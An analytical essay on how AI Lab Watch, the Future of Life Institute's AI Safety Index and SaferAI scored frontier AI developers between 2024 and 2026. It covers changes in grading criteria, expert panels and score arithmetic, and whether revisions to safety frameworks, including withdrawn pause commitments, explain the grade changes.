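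| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** |

Microsoft scored 3% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1%.

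None of the seven categories is for safety frameworks. Stein-Perlman was mostly interested in what companies did, so a new framework might not change a score. Five months after Meta and xAI published their first frameworks, both scored 1% for risk assessment. Nearly all of Meta's total came from its safety research.

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When a reader asked why he displayed so many numbers, he said that they were much better than nothing, that they conveyed a lot of real information, and that he didn't know of a better design. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of a huge amount of text. That is a sensible use, but it doesn't require a score of 5% to mean the same thing every year.

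Scores from the 2024 and 2025 scorecards can't be compared, because Stein-Perlman rewrote the content and didn't publish a score for any company under both versions. Comparing rankings is also unsafe. Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI in 2024 and ahead of it in 2025, but this could reflect the new criteria as easily as anything either company did. Research accounted for 2.7 of the 4 points by which Google DeepMind led in 2025.

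Scores within the second version are more comparable, at least in principle. July's scores can be compared with September's final scores in five of the seven categories. Most of these scores changed by a few points or not at all. The largest increases were in risk assessment, where Meta and xAI each went from 1% to 6%. At July's weights, that increase would add about 1.4 points to each company's total.

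Both companies had revised their frameworks in between, Meta on 14 July and xAI on 20 August. These increases are the closest AI Lab Watch came to recording the effect of a framework revision, but they are weak evidence. The site gave no reason for either, and two unrelated revisions would be unlikely to earn the same 5 points. Stein-Perlman also thought very little of xAI's revision. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a listing of his newsletter, includes a post titled "xAI's new safety framework is dreadful".

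Other changes suggest that he was still adjusting the criteria. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all lost between 2 and 4 points for safety research in those two months. The companies were very unlikely to have withdrawn research they had already published, so he had probably started to give some of it less credit, or to expect more.

Stein-Perlman gave his views on particular revisions in posts, as he had done for Anthropic's version 2.0, and those posts are more informative than the scores. When he stopped maintaining the site that September, he wrote that he might return to it or hand it over to someone else.

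## The Future of Life Institute's grades over four editions

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since December 2024, using the same letter scale and largely the same six domains. Anthropic has ranked first in every edition, and no company has scored above a C+.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
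| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | | | | F (0.33) |

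The scores of all five American and British developers rose between December 2024 and July 2025, some by a lot. Since December 2025, the top three companies' scores have barely changed, while Meta's has risen and xAI's has fallen by almost half. Very little of this can be traced to safety frameworks.

### From evidence to a grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first fill in a grading sheet for each domain, listing facts about each company under each indicator. The risk assessment sheet in the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) lists which companies had tested whether their models could help with biological weapons. It also describes a ten-hour trial in which Anthropic had 30 people answer harmful biology questions, some with its model Claude and some with only Google. The experts who grade the companies use a scale that roughly defines each letter. For risk assessment, an A required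 a detailed understanding of all the risks, with outside verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged.

The company survey covers information developers rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing policies, the terms on which outsiders test their models, and how they use new models internally before release. FLI copies the answers into the sheets.

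Each expert then gives a company one letter grade for the whole domain. Nobody grades the individual indicators, so an expert who thinks one of them matters most can let it decide the grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of the July 2025 experts did something like this with safety frameworks, concentrating on safeguards and governance because how well a company understands its risks is "kind of moot" if nobody has the power to act.

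Two rounds of averaging, first across experts and then across domains, turn the letters into an overall score. For OpenAI in December 2025, the second round, in the order risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing, was

(3.00 + 1.77 + 2.55 + 1.00 + 2.54 + 3.00) / 6 = 2.31

If the experts weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the ten information-sharing indicators would count for 1.7% of the total, and each of the four framework indicators would count for 4.2%.

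FLI doesn't publish how many experts graded each domain. For Current Harms in December 2025, the number was probably three, the minimum FLI required. Each letter grade converts to a number with one decimal place (a B- is 2.7), so the sum of three grades has at most one decimal place too. All eight companies' scores in that domain fit such a sum divided by three. For example, 2.43 is 7.3 divided by 3, and 1.77 is 5.3 divided by 3. If one of three experts graded a company a full letter lower, its domain score would fall by 0.33 and its overall score by 0.06.

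### Which editions can be compared

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Experts | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Companies that answered | xAI, Zhipu AI | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |
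| Evidence up to | 27 November 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |

The December 2024 scores can't be compared with any later ones because FLI's indicators and panel both changed for July 2025. FLI cut the list of indicators by almost a quarter and rewrote much of the rest. It dropped indicators on carbon offsets, data crawling, terms of service, boards of directors and mission statements, and replaced its eight indicators on safety frameworks with four from SaferAI. Yoshua Bengio left the panel for lack of time, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT took his place, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had to pause her work for that edition.

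The transparency domain shows how much changes in the indicators affected scores. In 2024 it covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers and what companies' leaders said about catastrophic risk, and FLI lowered the grade by one step for any company that had not engaged with its survey. In July 2025 FLI renamed the domain Information Sharing and moved lobbying to governance. It added indicators for whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions that steer a model) and a specification of how its models should behave. Survey engagement became one of six indicators. Anthropic's score in the domain rose from 1.63 to 3.70 and Google DeepMind's from 1.13 to 3.00, although neither company answered the survey in either edition. The domain accounts for about two-thirds of Anthropic's overall gain of 0.51.

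The July and December 2025 editions are more alike, with 31 of July's 33 indicators carried over to December. FLI removed two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and three indicators on voluntary commitments. The indicators for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety stayed the same, so scores in those three domains are more comparable between the two editions than the total scores.

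FLI also moved lobbying again, from governance to information sharing. The July 2025 panel had given it a lot of weight, marking down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing AI regulation and crediting Anthropic and xAI for supporting some of it. Once lobbying was gone, the governance scores moved in just the direction one would expect:

| Governance score | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
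| Google DeepMind | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| OpenAI | 1.70 | 2.54 |
| Meta | 0.85 | 1.28 |
| Anthropic | 3.70 | 2.82 |
| xAI | 1.85 | 1.20 |

Some of these changes may have other causes. Google DeepMind had described its whistleblowing policy in the survey for the first time. OpenAI had finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, and one expert called the result "far better than expected". But it would be a strange coincidence if five companies' governance had changed in a pattern that matched their views on regulation. The move also reduced lobbying's weight in the total, from one of five indicators in its domain to one of ten.

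The December 2025 and July 2026 editions are the best pair to compare. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept all 35 indicators and added two under Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use of AI, which had been a governance indicator in 2024. The survey was nearly identical. In the July 2026 report, FLI describes the panel as largely unchanged and welcomes Robert Trager as its new member. But Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman of Berkeley had left, so six of the eight December experts remained and the panel shrank to seven.

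Even for this pair, the scores reflect more than documents, because the experts also considered new models, new incidents and seven more months of corporate behaviour. FLI had also added summaries of AI laws in California, New York and Illinois to the sheets, which may have changed what some experts thought a company should do.

### OpenAI's lost plus

The 0.03 that cost OpenAI its C+ took it from 0.01 above the line to 0.02 below it.

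The Future of Life Institute is inconsistent about OpenAI's new grade. The grade is a C on the institute's website and in the scorecard of its July 2026 report, but the report's results chapter still lists it as "C+, 2.28".

The C is almost certainly correct. The Future of Life Institute's first three editions print a letter beside each of 126 domain scores, and every letter is consistent with rounding down. For example, a 0.67 was an F, although it was much closer to a D- (0.70). In the December 2025 report, Google DeepMind got a C for information sharing with the same score, 2.28. The C+ in the text may be left over from that report.

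OpenAI's two overall letter grades show little about how its performance changed. Its risk assessment score fell from 3.00 in December 2025 to below 2.70 in July 2026, based on its C+ that month. Its governance score fell from 2.54 to below 2.30, while its scores rose from 1.77 to at least 2.00 for current harms and from 1.00 to at least 1.30 for existential safety. These changes of several tenths of a point mostly cancelled out, but the remaining difference was enough to move the overall grade across a letter boundary.

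### The leaders without Current Harms

Since FLI added indicators only to Current Harms, an obvious check is to leave that domain out. But FLI published no domain scores for July 2026, only letters. Turning the letters back into numbers, with a C+ as 2.3 and so on, gives these averages:

| | All six domains, December 2025 | All six domains, July 2026 | Without Current Harms, December 2025 | Without Current Harms, July 2026 |
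|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.22 | 2.10 | 2.32 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.88 | 1.95 | 1.86 | 1.94 |

These figures are unreliable because a letter grade doesn't show where in its band a score lies. From December to July, Google DeepMind improved by 0.07 when calculated from its letter grades, but its published score fell by 0.07. In December, several of its domain scores were near the top of their bands. For example, it scored 2.68 for risk assessment, which was graded C+ and so counted as 2.3. In July, most of its domain scores must have been near the bottom of their bands.

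A better method is to calculate the average of the five domains other than Current Harms. The overall score is the average of all six domains, so multiplying it by six gives their sum. The letter grade for Current Harms gives a range for that domain, which can be subtracted from the sum. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 in July gives a sum of 15.96, and its B- for Current Harms means a score of at least 2.70 but below 3.00. The other five domains therefore add up to between 12.96 and 13.26, an average of 2.59 to 2.65, or up to 2.66 allowing for rounding in the published score. FLI published the domain scores for December, so that average can be calculated without a range.

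| Average without Current Harms | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.72 | 2.59 to 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.42 | 2.27 to 2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.07 | 1.95 to 2.02 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.38 to 1.45 |
| xAI | 1.30 | 0.63 to 0.79 |
| Z.ai | 1.14 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.89 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 0.89 | 0.36 to 0.43 |

So each of the three leaders scored roughly 0.1 lower outside Current Harms. Anthropic's total stayed level because its Current Harms grade rose from C+ to B-, and OpenAI's stayed nearly level because its grade rose from C- to C.

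That is surprising, since the new indicators cover wrongful-death lawsuits and military contracts, and the experts harshly criticized both. They may have been more impressed by the benchmark results, where Anthropic and OpenAI did best. The remaining experts may also have been more lenient than those who had left. So few people graded this domain that one departure could have produced most of OpenAI's gain.

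Anthropic's biggest drop was in risk assessment, where its score fell from 3.18 to below 2.70. This lowered its overall score by at least 0.08. One expert complained that the company had no independent audit of its testing. Anthropic regained some of the loss in governance because it had published the whistleblowing policy that it promised in December.

The Axios headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reflects what the experts wrote about weakened pause commitments. The leading companies' overall scores alone would hardly have justified it. Their scores in the other five domains fit the headline better, but most of those domains have little to do with pledges, and scores in them also fell for companies that had made no such pledges in a framework.

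### Companies that have no framework

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework by July 2026, so revisions can't have changed their scores. This makes them a useful comparison group. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Z.ai's score fell by 0.24, Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11 and DeepSeek's by 0.55.

The new indicators don't explain the lower scores of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Without the Current Harms domain, the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fell by more than their published totals did, and DeepSeek's still fell by about half a point. All three companies dropped to an F for risk assessment, from a D+ for Z.ai and a D for the other two, even though the six indicators in that domain had not changed.

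The companies may have got worse, or they may have stayed the same while the experts came to expect more. FLI tells the experts to grade on an absolute scale, but in the 2024 edition it also told them that stronger models probably carry more risk and that industry leaders should therefore meet a higher standard. An expert who applies the same reasoning over time will expect more testing of a 2026 model than of a 2025 one, so a company that tests exactly as before will lose marks.

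Z.ai's case makes it likely, though not certain, that the panel's judgement changed. In December 2025 the panel praised Z.ai as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, and gave it 1.50 for risk assessment. Seven months later, after Z.ai had again answered the survey, the panel found little of substance to assess.

The same companies' scores had risen sharply between July and December 2025, DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02 and Z.ai's from 0.62 to 1.12. Both also gained in the domain on safety frameworks, although neither had one. For the December edition, FLI added an explanation of Chinese AI regulation to the grading sheets, having warned in July that its approach was "rather Western-centric" and might be unfair to Chinese firms. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also joined the panel. The experts now gave credit for things that Chinese law requires,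 such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. DeepSeek's gain of 0.65 may therefore reflect very little change in what the company did.

It would be a mistake to treat the group's average fall in 2026, which was 0.30, as the effect of stricter grading and subtract it from every company's change. Doing so would give Anthropic an improvement of 0.29 and OpenAI one of 0.27. The group has only three members, and their falls differ by a factor of five. All three are Chinese companies that the panel judges partly by the regulations they operate under. A stricter expert might also lower a weak company's grade without changing a strong one's.

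The group shows that an overall score can move by 0.1 to more than 0.5 between editions without any framework revision. The leaders' changes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 are therefore too small to indicate anything about their frameworks.

### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Meta gained 0.22 and moved from sixth place to fourth. xAI lost 0.52 and fell from fourth to seventh. These changes are large enough to break down by domain. Together, the December scores and the July letter grades give a range for how much each domain raised or lowered the total.

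| Effect on the overall score | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | +0.02 to +0.09 | −0.08 to −0.03 |
| Current Harms | −0.11 to −0.06 | −0.09 to +0.02 |
| Safety Frameworks | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.08 to −0.03 |
| Existential Safety | −0.06 to +0.06 | −0.07 to +0.05 |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.00 to +0.07 | −0.20 to −0.08 |
| Information Sharing | +0.08 to +0.14 | −0.20 to −0.15 |
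| **Actual change** | **+0.22** | **−0.52** |

Information sharing did the most to raise Meta's grade. The company answered FLI's survey, which it had not done in December, and answering is one of the ten indicators in that domain. The experts also noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. In December they had given it the lowest score of any company for information sharing, partly because its leaders had publicly dismissed those risks. Meta had also carried out more internal and external tests of its models, which raised its grade for risk assessment.

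Meta's score would have risen more without Current Harms, where its grade fell from a D+ to a D-. One expert called Meta "notorious" for problems with children's safety and pointed to a $375 million jury finding. FLI's new indicator on safety incidents brought in this kind of evidence, so the change of rubric probably lowered Meta's score somewhat. Meta's new framework, published in April 2026, could have added at most 0.06 through the framework domain, a little over a quarter of the total gain.

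xAI lost most in information sharing and governance, which together account for between 0.23 and 0.40 of its fall. Its failure to answer the survey cost it credit for taking part, and probably cost it more in governance. xAI has no public whistleblowing policy. In December the experts had known about its internal one only from the survey, where the company had described who oversees complaints, how independent the investigations are and how it protects the people who complain. Its governance grade then was a D. Without a new response from xAI, it was an F.

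xAI may still have the same whistleblowing policy. If so, part of its fall reflects what it told FLI and not how it treats its staff. That is a fair thing for an index of transparency to penalise, but it has nothing to do with the framework that xAI rewrote between the two editions. The framework domain took at most 0.08 from its score.

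## 2026: pause commitments are withdrawn and the grades diverge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. In July, one of the experts on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) panel wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel nevertheless raised Anthropic's grade for its safety framework from C+ to B-.

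### What Anthropic removed and added

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promise to pause without the required safeguards, with an exception if rivals lack them | Delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Security against state hackers | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for automating entry-level research | One threshold, for fitting two years of AI progress into one |
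| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; cyberattacks under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons; AI research; sabotage by the model itself |
| Reporting | A report for each decision, with a public summary | A public Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future plans | Standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
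| Outside review | Yearly check of compliance | The same, plus review of some Risk Reports |
| Rivals with better safeguards | No commitment | An effort to match them at similar cost |

Anthropic now keeps two lists of safeguards. The first contains measures it will take regardless of what other companies do, such as maintaining its level 3 protections for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The second, which includes the strongest safeguards, contains what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations, but it doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

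The change to the AI research threshold also loosened the policy. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In their assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic dropped both the threshold and the requirement.

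The main addition is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic must explain what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections are in place and how much risk remains overall. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it thinks they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with competitors, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

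Anthropic must commission an outside review of these reports only if a model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and the company has also cut information from the public report that an outside safety researcher would consider important. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said none of its models yet required such a review, although it was running trials.

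Anthropic released four more versions by 8 July. In April it clarified that its AI research threshold referred to the pace at which capabilities improve. It kept the basic design at least through version 3.2, the one FLI assessed. That version has the same two lists, reporting schedule and narrow conditions for outside review. Version 3.3 came out eight days before FLI stopped collecting evidence but isn't on the grading sheet. Version 3.4 came out the day after the grades did.

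### Anthropic's reasons and the reactions

Anthropic argued that three problems had together made the old policy unworkable. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Second, governments had done little. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the higher levels on its own. The research institute RAND, which defines five levels of security for AI models, considers the highest "currently not possible".

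Williams and Freund describe two further arguments. If Anthropic paused development to build safeguards and its competitors didn't, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

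The point about incentives is good. If a company has to stop when it admits that a model is dangerous, outsiders have reason to doubt its assurances that a model is safe. But the same is true of any threshold with burdensome consequences, including the ones Anthropic kept. The argument supports having someone other than the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold at least as well as it supports dropping the pause.

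Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he called the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version. He stressed how much effort the level 3 protections had taken and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

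They disliked the new policy at first and warmed to it later. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or avoid by using its exception for rivals. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they pointed out that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway won't have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would loosen their policies too, without making the same additions.

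The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was more sceptical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the document to have some influence on what Anthropic does. But Anthropic had designed it to be flexible and could change it at any time, so he concluded that "the central principle is trust". He added that he would normally pay closer attention to the exact wording. If he is right, raters who score the wording learn less about what Anthropic will do than they did from earlier versions.

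Williams and Freund asked whether the new policy would do more good than the old one. SaferAI checks only whether a commitment is in the document, so a company can earn marks for a promise it would never have kept and lose them by honestly withdrawing it.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Under version 2.0, Anthropic started with strong safeguards, and the exception for rivals let it lower them if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, it instead starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead.

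In principle, under either rule, Anthropic has strong safeguards if every company is careful and can have weaker ones if its closest rivals are careless. But to weaken its safeguards under the old rule, Anthropic had to decide to use the exception, acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Under the new rule, the weaker safeguards are the default. Anthropic has promised to describe in its Risk Reports where it falls short of its own recommendations, which replaces some of the publicity lost with the old requirements.

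Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. In a close race, it may never have to delay anything.

The promise to match competitors works in the opposite direction, and Williams and Freund suggested that other companies adopt it. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective. This evidence will often be hard to get, especially about protection against theft, because companies rarely disclose what they do.

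Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first be satisfied that this won't increase the overall risk of severe harm, then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition requires little if the other developer has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI's only have to be slightly more protective.

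Under Meta's framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level if releasing it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe such as a biological attack. Read literally, that wording might not cover a model if a competitor's model already offered the same help. A model can also reach that level if its continued development would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and this test doesn't depend on other companies.

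Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. One of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) experts made the same complaint about "all the developers", including Google DeepMind. In their public statements in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also made a pause depend on their competitors. According to FLI, both endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

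### How the framework grades moved

Because FLI published only letters for July 2026, the table shows the smallest and largest change that would fit each one.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Possible change | Document FLI assessed in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.65) | B- | +0.05 to +0.34 | Version 3.2 and a second framework |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.55) | C+ | −0.25 to +0.14 | Same as in December |
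| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.45) | C | −0.45 to −0.16 | Version 3.1, replacing 3.0 |
| Meta | D+ (1.62) | C- | +0.08 to +0.37 | New framework alongside the old one |
| xAI | D+ (1.50) | D | −0.50 to −0.21 | Same as in December |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | −0.18 to +0.11 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | F (0.55) | D- | +0.15 to +0.44 | None |
| DeepSeek | F (0.55) | F | −0.55 to +0.14 | None |

The panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. It praised the definitions, thresholds and threat analysis. It also gave credit for making a named executive responsible for the policy, for the yearly compliance check, and for the outside review of Risk Reports.

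Neither OpenAI's grade nor its safety framework changed. The experts objected to the clause about competitors and to the provision that lets the company's leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence on each model. Both were already in the version the panel graded in December.

The panel praised Google DeepMind for linking each of its thresholds to one of RAND's security levels, but criticised it for having no audit, no clear decision-maker and no commitment to pause. Version 2.0 named internal councils that might approve the company's response to a dangerous model, whereas version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". It isn't obvious why the grade fell in 2026, because version 3.0 had no commitment to pause either and got a C+. Version 3.1 also expanded the section on misaligned models and added an early-warning threshold for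 models that can act stealthily.

The panel's comments suggest that Meta rose because of its new framework. The panelists liked the framework's analysis of how a catastrophe might happen, and FLI noted that it now covers loss of control. The panelists found its treatment of chemical and biological weapons inadequate because Meta doesn't disclose what test results would count as dangerous. They also complained that Meta's board has no stated power over releases.

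xAI's lower grade says nothing about its latest framework. FLI's July grading sheet still cites the Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which xAI had replaced on 30 December. The panel therefore appears to have lowered its grade for an unchanged document by at least 0.21. Its complaints, that xAI names no decision-maker and has no audit or oversight body, applied equally well in December.

Alibaba Cloud's grade rose although it had no safety framework to revise. FLI's scale gives an F to companies with no credible framework, so Alibaba should have kept its F. But FLI had added to the sheet a set of general safety commitments that Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek had signed with a Chinese research institute. These commitments raised the scores, even though FLI told the experts that they were "just for reference" and one expert dismissed them as generic. The panel also gave Alibaba and Z.ai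 some credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek had signed the same commitments and kept its F, so Alibaba's safety team may explain why its grade rose.

These cases make it hard to attribute small changes in the framework grades to revisions. One company's grade fell by at least 0.21 while its framework text stayed the same, and a company with no framework text gained at least 0.15. Anthropic's grade may have risen by as little as 0.05.

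### Did four companies weaken their pause commitments?

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios saw this as a sign that the voluntary safety system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement. The wording of the frameworks supports the institute's claim for three of the four companies, although the changes differ in size and timing.

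In version 1.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It now promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Meta's withdrawal of its pause commitment is almost as clear. In April 2026, Meta changed its framework's instruction for a model at the Critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". At the High threshold, one level down, it changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The old "Stop" instruction may have been weaker than it looked, because the December panel had complained that Meta did not define how it would halt development.

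Google DeepMind removed its commitment to pause in two steps. In 2024 it wrote that "we would put on hold further deployment or development". In February 2025 it said only that its response plan "may involve" a pause, and in September 2025 it removed that language too. FLI concludes that no commitment remains, which is right for training but too strong for releases, because Google DeepMind still says that it will release a model externally only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

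The evidence against OpenAI is the weakest. FLI points to a rule in the 2023 beta version that OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. It contrasts this with the current promise to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Because the old rule was about releasing models and the new one is about developing them, the comparison doesn't show that either has become weaker. OpenAI did loosen its framework by adding the clause about competitors, but it still commits to halting development.

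Only Anthropic and Meta made these changes between FLI's December and July editions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made theirs by September 2025, in documents that the panel graded in December. The framework grades rose for Anthropic and Meta even though both had just weakened their pause commitments. Google DeepMind's grade fell, although it had no such commitment left to weaken. FLI asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their commitments but makes no such request of OpenAI or Meta.

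### Why Anthropic's grade rose

The rise may have been as small as 0.05 points, because Anthropic's December score was only that far below a B-. The eight companies' framework scores that month all fit an average of six experts' grades and, with ordinary rounding, no other number of experts up to eight. If one of those six had raised Anthropic's grade by a single step, for example from B- to B, the average would have risen by 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05, to exactly 2.70, the minimum for a B-. Turnover on the panel could easily have had the same effect without any expert changing their mind.

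If the panel did think the framework had improved, it may have judged that the additions outweighed the lost promise. Williams and Freund reached roughly that view, and the panel's praise for outside review suggests that it did too. But some of the changes the panel credited were smaller than they seemed. None of Anthropic's models required an outside review when the policy came out. And the grading sheet describes the yearly compliance check as a "positive change from previous commitments", although Anthropic had promised one since version 2.0 in October 2024.

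A change in which documents FLI assessed may have mattered as much. In December, FLI assessed only the Responsible Scaling Policy. In July it also assessed Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that the company wrote to meet its legal obligations. The compliance document fills several gaps in the policy. It covers cyberattacks, which Anthropic had removed from the policy, and harmful manipulation. It also defines a serious risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The panel had asked for measurable thresholds in December, so this definition may have helped, but its figures closely follow those in California's law.

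FLI didn't treat the companies alike in this respect. The sheet omits the companion document that OpenAI published on 28 May, six days before the deadline for evidence, and xAI's framework of December 2025, which the company also wrote to comply with the California law.

The experts may also have rewarded detail more than firm commitments, which FLI's grading scale encourages. A grade of B requires a "robust framework" that covers the main risks, with defined thresholds and oversight, while a C is for a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. Neither description covers whether a company has promised to pause or has recently withdrawn such a promise. FLI also put its comparison of the old and new pause commitments in the sheet for a different domain, existential safety. Anthropic's grade in that domain also rose, from D to D+.

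Meta's higher grade fits this explanation, because Meta also published a longer framework with a weaker commitment to stop. Google DeepMind's lower grade does not fit it, because version 3.1 of its framework was, if anything, more detailed than version 3.0.

Finally, the critic and the people who raised the grade may have been different experts. FLI attributes the remark about Anthropic's retreat to "one reviewer" in its discussion of the frameworks, but to "reviewers" in the summary at the front of the report. The plural makes the panel look more united than it may have been. If six experts graded the domain again, this reviewer could have lowered Anthropic's grade by a full letter and the average would still have reached 2.70, provided four of the other five raised their grades by about one step each.

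As long as the individual grades stay confidential, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. FLI could settle much of this by publishing the grades anonymously, so readers could see whether the person who wrote the criticism had also marked Anthropic down. Grades for each indicator would show whether Anthropic had lost marks for its thresholds and gained them for governance. To measure the effect of the compliance document, the experts would have to grade Anthropic's policy once with the document and once without it.

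### What SaferAI's weights imply

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but FLI's report doesn't give the new scores. SaferAI's 2025 rubric still makes it possible to estimate how much a company's score should fall for dropping a pause commitment.

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet, *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025), lists the weights. Risk analysis makes up 25% of the total. Of that, 35% is for stating how much risk the company will accept, and 65% is for turning this into practical rules, including the rule about pausing. Those rules therefore account for about 16% of the total (0.25 × 0.65).

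On that sheet, Anthropic had 26% for risk analysis as a whole and 7% for stating its risk tolerance. Its score for the practical rules, *x*, follows from these:

0.35 × 7 + 0.65 × *x* = 26

*x* ≈ 36

The rules contributed about 5.9 points (0.1625 × 36) to Anthropic's total of 35. That is the most Anthropic could lose in this part of the rubric, even if SaferAI gave it nothing for its thresholds, safeguard targets and pause commitment.

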